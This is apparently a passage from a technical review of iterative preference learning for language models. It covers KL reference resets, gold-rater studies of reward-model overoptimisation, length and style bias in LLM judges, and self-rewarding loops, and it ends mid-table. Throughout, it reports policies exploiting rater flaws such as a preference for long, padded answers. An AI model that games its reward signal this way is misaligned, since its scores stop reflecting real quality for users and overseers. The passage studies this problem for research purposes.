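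Developers reset the reference because a fixed one limits how much the policy can change. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that in long reinforcement-learning runs the KL term can eventually dominate the loss, after which the policy hardly changes. To prevent this, it periodically replaces the reference with a recent snapshot of the policy. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024), a policy trained with an updated reference scored 83.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, against 79.9% with a fixed one, but its answers quickly became less varied.

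Ackermann and colleagues (2026) tested the β/T prediction directly. They trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, using an 8-billion-parameter gold rater instead of people for both the original comparisons and the final judgements. A run with β = 0.3 and resets reached roughly the same reward-model score as a run with β = 0.06 and no resets, at about the point the formula predicts. But the run with resets had a much higher true reward, which the formula doesn't predict. Resets raised the smallest Pythia policy's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed value of β matched that. Resets clearly helped three of the four policies and made little difference to the fourth.

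Their explanation is that continuing to train after the score has levelled off moves the policy to a "flat" region, where small changes to its weights barely affect the score and the reward model is more accurate. These runs reset the reference every 200 steps of reinforcement learning. Resetting it in offline DPO made almost no difference, so the benefit may not carry over to iterative DPO.

Some evidence, however, favors penalizing a model for moving away from its starting point. Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *RSPO*, point out that most self-play methods, including SPPO, have no such penalty. Adding one to SPPO raised its length-controlled win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 28.5% to 35.4% with Mistral-7B, and by smaller amounts with two other models. The rater in that comparison was PairRM, a small reward model, and the judge was a language model.

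These results don't necessarily conflict. In the worked example, a reset helps before round 2 and hurts afterwards, and with a less accurate rater, resets start to hurt sooner. A strong reward model with a conservative β may allow several useful resets, while a 0.4-billion-parameter rater may allow very few.

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) also compared these two arrangements, but without a reward model. It gave a model traits such as misanthropy and then ran repeated cycles of DPO. When every cycle restarted from the initial model and used it as the reference, the traits did not grow stronger, as expected with a fixed target.

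### A good fit for the first policy's answers only

The worked example assumed a reward model that was wrong from the start, but a reward model can also be accurate at first and become wrong as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains overoptimisation as this kind of distribution shift. The reward model learns from one distribution of answers and then has to score answers from another.

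Let L_i(θ) be the average loss of a reward model with weights θ on pairs written by the policy in round i. With unlimited comparisons of the first policy's answers, training finds the weights θ_1 that minimise L_1. The best weights for round i are θ_i, the ones that minimise L_i. By definition,

L_i(θ_1) ≥ L_i(θ_i)

and the two sides are usually equal only in the first round. More comparisons of the first policy's answers bring the reward model closer to θ_1, and do nothing to bring it closer to θ_i.

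The argument depends on the assumption that no setting of the reward model's weights reproduces people's preferences exactly. If one did, it would be the best setting for every policy, and training on enough data from the first policy would find it.

Suppose the true value of an answer x hundred words long is 4x − x², which rises up to 200 words and then falls, and suppose the reward model can only fit a straight line. If the first policy's answers average 100 words, the best line rises by about 2 points per hundred words. This line describes those answers well, and a million more comparisons of them wouldn't change it, but it also rewards the policy for writing more. Once the answers average 300 words, the best line falls by 2 points per hundred words, while the fixed reward model's line still rises.

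Ackermann and colleagues give a similar illustration of their own, using a small neural network as the reward model and a bumpy true reward over two dimensions. The reward model ranked the first policy's actions well but became less accurate as the policy changed, and the true reward rose and then dropped. They also use this result to motivate a correction that reweights the old comparisons.

It is harder to say how much of the trouble in real language models comes from this. A reward model with billions of weights can represent much more than a straight line, but its training data is limited. Some of its mistakes on new answers may come from having seen too few like them, and more comparisons from the first policy could help with those. The errors also don't depend only on distance from the first policy. In the 2026 experiments with resets, the reward model's loss on the current policy's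 answers fell again late in each stretch between resets, even though nobody had retrained it.

### Measuring true quality with a gold rater

Researchers can detect overoptimisation only if they can measure true quality separately from the reward model's score. Using human raters for this means buying thousands of comparisons at many points in training. In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found a cheaper method, which most later experiments have copied.

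"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human comparisons, as a "gold" rater and treated its scores as the truth. The gold rater labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The study trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels, then optimised a policy against one of them. Because scoring answers with the gold rater takes little compute, the study could track both the true reward and the smaller model's score.

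They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other, best-of-n, leaves the policy's weights alone: the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks one. They measured how far each had moved from the starting policy by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, KL = log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of sixteen answers costs about 1.8. True reward followed two curves:

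best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

Here a measures how fast true reward rises at first, b measures how strongly overoptimisation reduces it, and each method has its own values for both. For best-of-n, true reward peaks at d = a/(2b). The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

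Larger reward models had a smaller b. More comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A larger policy did not overoptimise more. True reward peaked at almost the same distance for the 6-billion-parameter policy as for the 1.2-billion-parameter one. In reinforcement learning, the KL penalty worked like early stopping. The policy stopped moving away from its starting point sooner, but the true reward at any given distance was the same as without the penalty. That fits the idea behind the β/T formula, that only the end point matters, but not the later results with resets. Gao and colleagues warned that the KL penalty result might depend on their training settings.

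They attributed most of the decline to answers unlike those the reward model had trained on, again using length as their example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model will keep scoring them higher even after the extra words stop helping. They did not expect to see gaming, in which a policy actively manipulates its rater, because their models weren't capable enough, and they advised caution in applying the curves to models that are.

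If the gold rater that stands in for people shares an error with the smaller reward model, the experiment counts the error as quality, and overoptimisation looks milder than it is. Gao and colleagues note that their set-up also leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what people really want. Lambert describes a related check by Bai and colleagues, who split a set of human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. At around 150,000 training samples, a policy's gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second. This test can't detect the labellers' own biases, since both halves would contain them.

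Aouad and colleagues' paper, from September 2026, adds how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their simplified model, the gain in true reward over the starting policy is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true reward among the starting policy's answers, K is the KL divergence from that policy, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of them relevant to a given prompt. The ceiling on the data side rises very slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37%. Experiments over that range, with best-of-n up to 8,192, fitted the square root of log M closely, although for the smallest reward model plain log M fitted almost as well.

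In a closed loop, M keeps the value it had before the first round. If the developer keeps resetting the reference, K grows with every round. The loop therefore uses more and more KL while the limit stays fixed, and past that limit the policy can move further from where it started without any expected gain in quality.

### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

Overoptimisation also occurs with DPO, even though it has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, on summarisation, with policies of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and GPT-4 as the judge. With all three methods, win rates rose as the policy moved away from the reference and then fell. The curve Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning also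 fitted these results well.

The decline also came early. With a weak penalty, most runs peaked in the first quarter of a single pass over the data. IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between winner and loser instead of an ever wider one, was less prone to this decline. The largest policy trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

The smallest policy relied much more on length than the larger ones did. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with limited capacity relies on simple features. But correcting for length didn't remove the hump, and may have made it worse, so length can't have been the only feature involved.

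These were offline runs on one fixed set of comparisons, so they aren't direct evidence of what happens over several rounds, but they show that a policy can pass its peak within the first round. Dong and colleagues' recipe makes two passes over the pooled pairs in each of its three rounds.

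## What do experiments with a fixed reward model show after several rounds?

Most published loops with a fixed reward model stop after three rounds, and the final policy usually does much better on chatbot benchmarks than the starting policy. The results are less reassuring in studies that also track answer length, performance on mathematics, or the score after each round. Very few studies have asked people to judge the answers.

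Three benchmarks recur in these experiments, and all three use a language model as the judge. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions, and for each one GPT-4 Turbo chooses between the policy's answer and an answer that GPT-4 Turbo wrote. The policy's win rate is the share of instructions on which its answer is chosen. A length-controlled version, explained below, estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. Arena-Hard works similarly, with 500 harder queries. In MT-Bench, a GPT-4 model gives answers to 80 questions a score out of ten.

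### A loop that worked

Dong and colleagues ran the best-documented successful loop, which lasted three rounds. Both the policy and the fixed reward model started from 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models.

| Training | Length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K (school mathematics) | Answer length relative to the main loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 10.2% | 5.6% | 74.2% | – |
| Offline DPO | 22.5% | 22.4% | 79.8% | – |
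| Loop, own reward model | 31.3% | 29.1% | 80.7% | 100% |
| The same, with a length penalty | 38.1% | 22.1% | 78.8% | 58% |
| Loop, UltraRM-13B as rater | 20.7% | 24.3% | 78.9% | 114% |

The main loop tripled the SFT model's length-controlled win rate and beat offline DPO by about nine points. It also beat Meta's chat version of the same model, which scored 22.9%. Truthfulness scores rose by at least seven points over the SFT model, while scores on two coding benchmarks fell by less than two points. Some of the lead over offline DPO may come from the wide mix of datasets used to train the reward model rather than from the rounds.

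The results depended heavily on the choice of reward model. With UltraRM-13B instead, three rounds produced longer answers and a length-controlled win rate below that of offline DPO. Dong and colleagues think UltraRM may favour things like heavily commented code, which looks helpful but which people find useless. Training loss was lower with UltraRM, perhaps because its preferences were simpler to learn, so a lower loss does not mean the reward model is better.

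Dong and colleagues added a length penalty that subtracts 0.001 points per character from the reward model's score before the loop picks winners and losers. An answer that is 1,000 characters longer than its rival has to score one point higher to tie. The penalty cut answer length by 42% and raised the length-controlled win rate by seven points, but it lowered the Arena-Hard score by seven points. They suspect that Arena-Hard's judge favours long answers. The shorter answers may also have left out something useful, and these results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

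Dong and colleagues did not publish the policy with the highest benchmark scores. They could reach 44.8% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and 35.7% on Arena-Hard, but performance on the academic benchmarks then dropped significantly. They chose the published version after people looked at its answers to some randomly chosen prompts, so human judgement helped decide which policy to present even though no new human labels entered the loop.

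### What a 0.4-billion-parameter rater can do

A useful rater can be much smaller than the policy. In January 2024 the machine-learning company Snorkel AI trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 with three rounds of DPO, using PairRM, a reward model trained on human preference data, to pick the best and worst of five answers to each prompt. The policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 17.1% to 26.4%, but its GSM8K score fell from 41.9% to 36.8%.

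Those figures describe only the end of the loop. The SPPO paper, which introduced the self-play method from the previous section, reran iterative DPO with the same starting model and rater, and measured every round.

| Round | PairRM prefers the policy to the starting model | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Average length (characters) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 14.7% | 17.1% | 1,676 | 41.9% |
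| 1 | 63.3% | 20.4% | 23.8% | 1,723 | 40.3% |
| 2 | 67.0% | 24.5% | 24.2% | 2,028 | 40.0% |
| 3 | 75.0% | 23.4% | 22.3% | 2,189 | 32.3% |

These results look like overoptimisation. The PairRM score improved most in round 1 and rose another eight points in round 3, while in round 3 both AlpacaEval scores fell and the mathematics score dropped by nearly eight points. The AlpacaEval drop is small enough to be noise in a single training run, but the mathematics drop is harder to dismiss. The researchers also tuned each round's settings to maximise the PairRM score, which must have made the policy more likely to exploit PairRM's errors.

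IPO, a method related to DPO, resisted overoptimisation best in Rafailov and colleagues' offline tests but did worse here. PairRM ranked IPO's third-round policy above the starting model 80.9% of the time, the highest figure for any method. But IPO's length-controlled win rate fell from a peak of 23.8% in round 1 to 20.1%, while its answers grew to 2,760 characters. The researchers attributed this to PairRM's bias towards longer answers.

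SPPO, with the same rater and starting model, improved every round on the length-controlled measure, from 24.8% to 26.9% to 28.5%. So a loop with a small fixed rater can still improve at round 3. The outcome also depends on how strongly the training method optimizes for the rater's preferences.

### Answers that nearly tripled GPT-4's length

Liu and colleagues found the clearest case of drift, which was toward longer answers. They trained OpenChat-3.5, a policy with 7 billion parameters, using Starling-RM-34B as the fixed reward model to choose between two answers to each prompt. Round 1 used existing answers from the public dataset Nectar, and the next two rounds used the policy's own answers. Without a length penalty, the average answer on AlpacaEval 2 reached about 5,600 characters by round 3, compared with about 2,000 for GPT-4.

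| Training | Length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 | Raw AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.7% | 12.4% | 13.0% | 6.59 |
| Offline DPO | 29.6% | 30.4% | 22.1% | 6.50 |
| Three rounds, no length penalty | 45.5% | 57.6% | 18.1% | 6.41 |
| Three rounds, length penalty | 50.5% | 50.3% | 20.7% | 7.02 |

One sentence in the paper gives the plain loop's length-controlled win rate as 12%. This appears to be a mistake, because 12 points is the gap between the loop's raw and length-controlled win rates in the results table.

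The plain loop did very well on AlpacaEval. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the 7-billion-parameter model's answers to its own 57.6% of the time, and the length-controlled rate was also far above that of offline DPO. But the Arena-Hard score was four points lower than with offline DPO, and the MT-Bench score was lower than before training. If Arena-Hard's judge does favour long answers, these had grown past the length it rewards.

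The paper prints one such answer, to the question of why the moon is visible during the day. The answer lists six numbered reasons, including equinoxes and lunar eclipses, then gives a summary, then adds another paragraph about pollution and cloud cover. One of the reasons confuses a lunar eclipse with the "ring of fire" of an annular eclipse, which is an eclipse of the sun.

### How the length penalty works

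Liu and colleagues put their penalty into the DPO loss, whereas Dong and colleagues had put theirs into the reward. Let m be the usual DPO margin, which is the winner's log-ratio minus the loser's, and let Δ be the number of tokens (word pieces) by which the winner is longer. The loss becomes

loss = −log σ(β · m + α · Δ)

with α = 0.02. The reference policy resets to the latest checkpoint, so m is zero at the start of each round. Suppose that the winner is 100 tokens longer than the loser. Then α · Δ is 2, the sigmoid is already at 0.88, and there is little loss left for training to remove. If the winner is 100 tokens shorter, the sigmoid starts at 0.12 and the loss is large. The strength of the initial push on the policy is proportional to one minus the sigmoid, so the shorter winner gets about 7.4 times the push of the longer one. Without the penalty the two would be equal.

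With the length penalty applied from round 2, average length stayed close to 2,000 characters, and the length-controlled win rate rose from 29.4% to 42.1% and then to 50.5%. The loop without the penalty did worse on every measure in the table except the raw win rate, which favours longer responses.

This repair depended on already knowing what was wrong. Liu and colleagues could see the answers getting longer and count the tokens, and they knew roughly what length to aim for because the top models on the leaderboard averaged about 2,000 characters. To correct overconfident wording in the same way, a developer would first have to notice it and find a way to measure it. Even for verbosity, length is only a proxy, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, since some questions may need long answers.

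The penalty also did not stop GSM8K scores from falling. They went from 73.7% after round 1 to 66.4% after round 2 and 65.8% after round 3, although the answers were no longer growing. Mathematics scores also fell in the PairRM loops that used DPO or IPO, but they held up in the SPPO loop and rose in Dong and colleagues' loop. Dong and colleagues' reward model had been trained on many comparisons of mathematical and coding answers, which may have helped. However, their run with UltraRM, which is much weaker at judging reasoning, also ended above the SFT model on GSM8K. Their fixed reference policy could have helped just as much.

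### An evaluator with the rater's tastes

A rising win rate is good evidence of improvement only if the evaluator doesn't make the same mistakes as the rater. There was good reason to worry about this in Liu and colleagues' study, because GPT-4 produced the rankings in Nectar, the dataset used to train Starling-RM-34B, and also judged the finished policy. If GPT-4 favors some style of answer, the reward model could learn that preference and pass it on to the policy, and GPT-4 would then rate the policy more highly for it.

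In the previous section's worked example, the rater overrated padded answers by one point, and the policy's true value fell after round 2. An evaluator that overrates padded answers by only 0.6 points would still miss this decline. Its mean score for the policy rises from 0.71 at the start to 0.99 in round 2 and 1.10 in round 10. Any such bias above half a point has this effect, because the evaluator then ranks a padded answer above a good one.

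Snorkel AI's *How Snorkel topped the AlpacaEval leaderboard (and why we’re not there anymore)* (2024) describes such an overlap in the company's own result. The benchmark's judge and PairRM both favoured longer answers, which encouraged the policy to write them. The company asked the leaderboard's maintainers to adjust for length. The adjustment lowered the win rate of its best entry, in which PairRM also chose the best of 16 answers to each question, from 34.9% to 30.0%. Without that extra selection, the policy's raw win rate was 15.5 points higher than the starting model's and its length-controlled win rate was 9.3 points higher, so about 60% of the apparent gain remained after the correction.

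### What length control corrects

The length-controlled win rate comes from Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. They fitted a formula that predicts the judge's choices from three things:

P(policy wins) = σ(model term + length term + instruction term)

length term = φ · tanh(length difference / its standard deviation)

The model term measures the policy's overall quality, and the instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The fitted coefficient φ measures how much length affects the judge. The tanh function levels off at −1 and 1, so each further increase in length has less effect. Setting the length term to zero and averaging over all instructions gives the length-controlled win rate.

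Length control removes most of the advantage of padding. When Dubois and colleagues told a GPT-4 model to be either concise or detailed, its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with public votes on Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models. This is good evidence that the corrected benchmark ranks different models much as people do, but weaker evidence that it does so for successive versions of one model in a loop, because each version has had more training against a rater that may share the judge's biases.

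Length control can also fail when nearly all of a policy's answers are long. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the formula needs both long and short answers from a model to estimate the effect of length, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. This problem may have affected Liu and colleagues' plain loop. If almost every answer was far longer than GPT-4 Turbo's, the tanh would have been close to 1 and the length term nearly constant. The regression can't separate a constant length term from the model term, and its settings favour attributing the effect to the model. The length-controlled rate of 45.5% could then be much too high, which would fit the poor results on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench.

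Length is only one of the features that sway a judge, and a correction covers only the features someone has thought to include. Dubois and colleagues mention that their method does not correct for lists or for a model's preference for its own writing, both known biases. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which introduced Arena-Hard, extends the correction to the density of headers, bold text and lists. With this "style control", asking a model for more detail no longer improves its score.

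Newer judges still have these problems. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found style bias ranging from 0.10 to 0.76 in its language-model judges before any correction. Verbosity bias varied between model families, so a correction tuned on one company's judge may not work on another's. A judge's settings can also affect scores. Dong and colleagues' policy scored 37.2% instead of 31.3% under a different AlpacaEval configuration, which they say agrees better with people. That difference is larger than the third-round fall in the PairRM experiment.

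### Longer loops and human judges

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 go beyond three rounds. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) ran up to six rounds of DPO, but on the narrow task of turning a language model's internal activations back into text. It also chose the checkpoint by validation performance instead of using the last one. *BideDPO* (2025) trained an image generator for four rounds. The generator improved for three rounds and got slightly worse in the fourth. The researchers suspect it had begun to fit the quirks of their automated scorer.

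But performance can decline within three rounds. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B with UltraRM-13B as the fixed rater, flipped 10% of the labels at random in every round, and reset the reference model each time. The policy peaked in round 2 and got worse in round 3, as some self-rating models also do. GPT-4.1-nano judged the win rates, while the study's "gold" reward came from UltraRM, the same model that had labelled the training data. Fu and Xue attribute the decline to noise that builds up through the resets. But random flips should mostly average out over 12,000 examples, and UltraRM is known to score longer responses higher, so a systematic error seems at least as likely a cause.

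A drop in score in one round isn't necessarily a sign of drift. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) averaged three training runs for each of several methods related to iterative DPO, and the scores still rose and fell between rounds. One method got worse on AlpacaEval 2 in round 2 and recovered in round 3. Another fell from 52.4% to 50.8% on Arena-Hard in round 3. Most of the other studies appear to use a single run per method, so changes of a point or two in their results are very weak evidence of a real change.

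The simulation by Zhang and colleagues avoids the problem of a biased evaluator because it replaces people with a gold rater and treats that rater's score as the true reward. With clean labels, the policy's true reward was still rising when the experiment ended, gaining half a point in round 3. With 45% of the labels flipped, the policy was already worse than the SFT model after round 1.

These experiments provide little evidence about today's largest models, since the policies in the chat studies with a known fixed rater have between 2.8 and 8 billion parameters. They also provide little evidence about what people would think of the answers. Dong and colleagues' check on random prompts was informal, and Liu and colleagues list their reliance on GPT-4 as a limitation.

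The closest thing to a proper human test comes from a loop in which developers kept collecting human feedback. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes successive versions of a social chat model in production. The developers compared each of several new versions with the one before it, using both human evaluators and the reward model. The reward model overestimated the win rate of every new version tested. It predicted win rates between 53.6% and 57.6%, but human evaluators preferred the new versions only 50.2% to 52.5% of the time.

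## What happens when the rater is trained on its own labels?

A developer who can't pay for fresh human labels can have the rater label the policy's new answers and then train the rater on those labels. The rater can be a separate reward model or the policy itself. Either way, the rater changes each round without new human judgement, so it can be trained on its own mistakes.

### Why a model can't learn from all of its own guesses

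A reward model's guess about an unlabelled pair is a pseudo-label. Suppose the model gives answer a a probability p of beating answer b, and the developer trains it to predict p. Writing q for the model's prediction during training, the loss on that pair is

loss = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

and its slope with respect to the score gap r(a) − r(b) is q − p. At the start of training q equals p, so the slope is zero and the weights don't move.

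Most methods round the reward model's predicted probability, so the answer it favours counts as a certain winner. Training on these labels does change the weights, but it only makes the model more confident in the ranking it already gave. He, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* that training on all of the pseudo-labels does not change performance.

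Rounding can also do harm. The push on a pair is proportional to 1 − p, so it is nine times as strong at p = 0.55 as at p = 0.95, and training changes the model most on pairs where it is nearly guessing. In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on half of a set of human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, then added pseudo-labels for two new summaries of each remaining post. Accuracy on held-out human comparisons fell from 70.9% to 70.2%.

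### Keeping only the confident labels

He and colleagues keep a pseudo-label only if the model gives the winner a probability of at least 0.8. In each of three rounds, the current model relabels the whole pool, the filter drops the uncertain pairs, and the model trains on the rest together with the original labelled pairs. For two of the three models they tested, the pool came from eight public preference datasets with most of the labels hidden. At least one of these, UltraFeedback, has labels from GPT-4 instead of people. They evaluated the models on RewardBench, which has 2,985 answer pairs with a known better answer.

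| Reward model | Labelled pairs used | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | With all the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 175,000 | 52.4% | 55.3% | 62.2% | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 43,750 | 68.8% | 79.0% | 82.8% | 84.2% | 86.2% |
| PairRM (already a reward model) | 0 | 58.0% | 68.7% | 69.0% | 70.1% | – |

With labels for one-sixteenth of the data, the Llama model closed 88% of the gap to training on the full dataset. Most of the gain came in the first two rounds. A policy trained on the improved Gemma model's labels scored 2.29 out of ten on MT-Bench, compared with 1.76 for one trained on the original model's labels.

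These labels contain only the model's own judgments, but the confident pairs likely produce the gain by teaching the model new signs of quality. For example, a model that can already detect a wrong final answer may learn from such pairs that skipped steps are a bad sign, and then use this on problems where it can't check the answer.

Mistakes can spread in the same way. Take the earlier worked example, in which the reward model scores good answers 1, padded answers 1.5 and bad answers 0. Its confidence in each ranking is:

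| Ranking | Score gap | Confidence | Correct? | Passes a 0.8 filter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good over bad | 1.0 | 73% | Yes | No |
| Padded over good | 0.5 | 62% | No | No |
| Padded over bad | 1.5 | 82% | Yes | Yes |

At first, every label that passes the filter is correct, and the winner is always a padded answer. Training on these pairs raises the score for padding, which widens the gap between padded and good answers. Once that gap reaches 1.39 points, labels that wrongly rank a padded answer above a good one pass the filter too. The original labelled pairs work against this, but they made up only 56% of Gemma-2B's training data in round 1 and about 43% after that.

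The RewardBench results show some sign of this. The benchmark's Chat category favours long answers, and its Chat Hard category favours short ones. Over the three rounds, PairRM's accuracy on Chat Hard fell from 53.3% to 43.0%, which is below chance, although its overall average rose by 12 points. A spreading length bias could cause this drop, but so could some other effect of the new training data. Llama3-8B improved on Chat Hard from 40.8% to 59.2%, and Gemma-2B stayed at about 36%. He et al. attribute the difference to model size. They acknowledge that a weak starting model could spread errors through training, but expect the filter to prevent most of this.

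### Labelling only the best and worst answers

Pace and colleagues raise confidence by choosing easier pairs. The policy writes 64 answers to a prompt, and a preference model picks the best and worst as the pseudo-labelled pair. On the Reddit data, this raised the reward model's accuracy from 70.9% to 72.5%. When the reward model picked the best of 64 answers, its pick beat the SFT model's answer 90.4% of the time, up from 85.2%. The judge was a separate model trained on held-out human comparisons.

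They also prove that if the preference model's probability is within ε of the true one for every possible pair, then with enough answers per prompt the pseudo-label is correct with probability at least 1 − 2ε. Enough answers will include a pair with a certain winner, and the model's prediction for that pair is at least 1 − ε. The chosen pair has the highest prediction of any pair, so its prediction is also at least 1 − ε, and its true probability is at least 1 − 2ε. With ε = 0.1, at least 80% of labels are right.

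The guarantee depends on ε covering every possible pair, so a model that is accurate on average but badly wrong about padded answers has a large ε and gets no useful guarantee. Picking extremes also tends to select the answers with the largest errors, as happened in the fixed-rater loops, though Pace and colleagues saw no such effect with up to 64 answers.

Their accuracy gain is also less of a self-improvement than it looks. The labels came from a model that compares two answers side by side and was already 72.5% accurate on the Reddit data. The reward model scores one answer at a time, and its accuracy rose only to the labeller's level.

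When Pace and colleagues repeated the procedure after training the policy, the accuracy gain on human comparisons shrank, but the reward model's best-of-64 picks kept improving. They attribute this to the human comparisons covering older answers, which differ from those the policy now writes. This explanation is plausible, but automated judges rated the picks, so a bias that the judges share with the reward model could produce the same pattern.

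### Votes and written reasons

Many newer reward models write a short critique before choosing an answer. In *GRAM-R²*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained one on a million labelled pairs, then ran three rounds of self-training, each on 500,000 new unlabelled pairs. To keep errors from spreading, they labelled each new pair by majority vote over several runs of the model and discarded labels below a confidence threshold. A second model then wrote a justification for each remaining label, and they used simple rules to remove justifications that were missing, malformed or too long.

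Voting removes random errors but does little about bias, because all the votes come from the same weights. The justifications may make wrong labels more harmful, because the second model has to argue for whatever label it receives, and the rules check only the form of the argument. On the benchmark RM-Bench, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 10.1 points above an ordinary reward model. It isn't clear how much of this gain came from self-training, since the method also added justifications to the million labelled pairs.

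Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, use no human labels in this stage of training. The model judges each pair eight times, with +1 for a vote for one answer and −1 for the other, and the pseudo-label is

label = sign(average of current votes + average of past labels for the pair)

A pair earns no reward if the average of its current votes and the average of its past labels cancel. Including past labels makes training steadier, but it also makes early mistakes harder to correct. If all of a pair's past labels were wrong, even a unanimous vote for the right answer only brings the sum to zero. The method also gives a small extra reward to critiques that resemble the model's other critiques of the same pair, as long as their verdict matches the pseudo-label.

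| Training of Qwen3-8B as a reward model | Average over five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 70.9% |
| Majority vote of the current model | 71.7% |
| Current votes and past labels | 72.2% |
| The same, with the reward for similar critiques | 73.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on real labels | 72.5% |

The pseudo-labels did about as well as real labels, and the full method did better. All of the full method's lead came from an extra reward for critiques, which the run with real labels didn't get. Liang and colleagues raised accuracy from 63.8% to 67.7% on the one benchmark built from people's choices on Arena, so the model didn't just become more consistent with itself.

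Consistency can still be a poor filter. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, studied reasoning models that train on questions they write themselves. The share of invalid questions grew over the rounds, and keeping only questions on which the model's answers agreed raised it further. The study used mathematics questions, not preference pairs, but in both cases the filter assumes that agreement means correctness.

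### A policy that grades itself

In the second arrangement, the model being trained grades its own answers, so there is no separate reward model. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama 2 70B in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They first used supervised fine-tuning to train it on 3,200 human-written examples of instructions with good answers and 1,630 examples of how to judge an answer. A model wrote the critiques and scores in the judging examples, and the researchers kept those whose scores agreed with human rankings.

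In each round, the policy wrote four answers to a prompt and scored each one out of five, following instructions that award points for qualities such as relevance, completeness and clarity. Because scores varied between runs, the policy scored every answer three times and the researchers averaged the results. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair for DPO.

| Model | New self-labelled pairs | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Average answer length (characters) | Agreement with human rankings | GSM8K |
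|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human examples only | 0 | 9.94% | 1,092 | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| After one round | 3,964 | 15.38% | 1,552 | 80.4% | 59.3% |
| After two rounds | 6,942 | 20.44% | 2,552 | 81.7% | 57.7% |

The win rate doubled, a striking result for so little human data. But these are raw win rates from before the benchmark had a length-controlled version, and the answers became 2.3 times as long. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have contributed. They also compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written each one, and the later versions did better. This supports the automated results, but the test was small and the researchers were rating their own models.

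The most surprising claim in "Self-Rewarding Language Models" is that the policy became a better judge during self-training, although the self-labelled pairs contained no examples of judging. Most of the improvement came before the loop started, when adding examples of judging to the initial training data raised the model's agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%. The two rounds of self-training added only three percentage points on a test set of 541 examples, so chance could account for some of that gain. People also wrote the test answers, so the test doesn't measure whether the judge stayed accurate on the policy's own answers, which grew longer every round.

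The model did not improve at mathematics. Its AlpacaEval win rate stayed flat on mathematics and logical reasoning, and its GSM8K score fell by 2.6 points, though its MT-Bench score for mathematics, code and reasoning combined rose slightly, from 3.83 to 4.17 out of ten. A model can't correctly label a pair of solutions if it can't tell which one is right. Yuan and colleagues conclude that their method mainly helps a model make better use of knowledge it already has.

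The model also had outside help, so it wasn't improving on its own judgement alone. A fixed copy of Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had trained with human feedback, wrote the new prompts, and Anthropic's Claude 2 compared checkpoints to decide when to stop training.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tried to train the judging directly. Its model compares its own judgements of an answer, and the ones it prefers become training data for the judge. But because the same model makes these comparisons, a bias shared by all its judgements can persist.

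### Gains that disappear in the third round

Yuan and colleagues stopped after two rounds of self-labelling. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran a third in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*. Their method, DICE, starts from a policy that has already had one round of DPO and uses the policy's log-ratio as the rater. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the answers with the highest and lowest log-ratios, after a penalty for length, form a new preference pair. DICE also mixes in original preference pairs, which make up half the training data for one model and a tenth for the other. These original pairs come from UltraFeedback, so GPT-4 labelled them rather than humans.

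Chen and colleagues compared DICE with a baseline in which the policy scores its own answers out of five, as in Yuan and colleagues' loop but without training on judging examples. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Starting model and rater | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, DICE | 12.69% | 19.03% | 20.71% | 14.02% |
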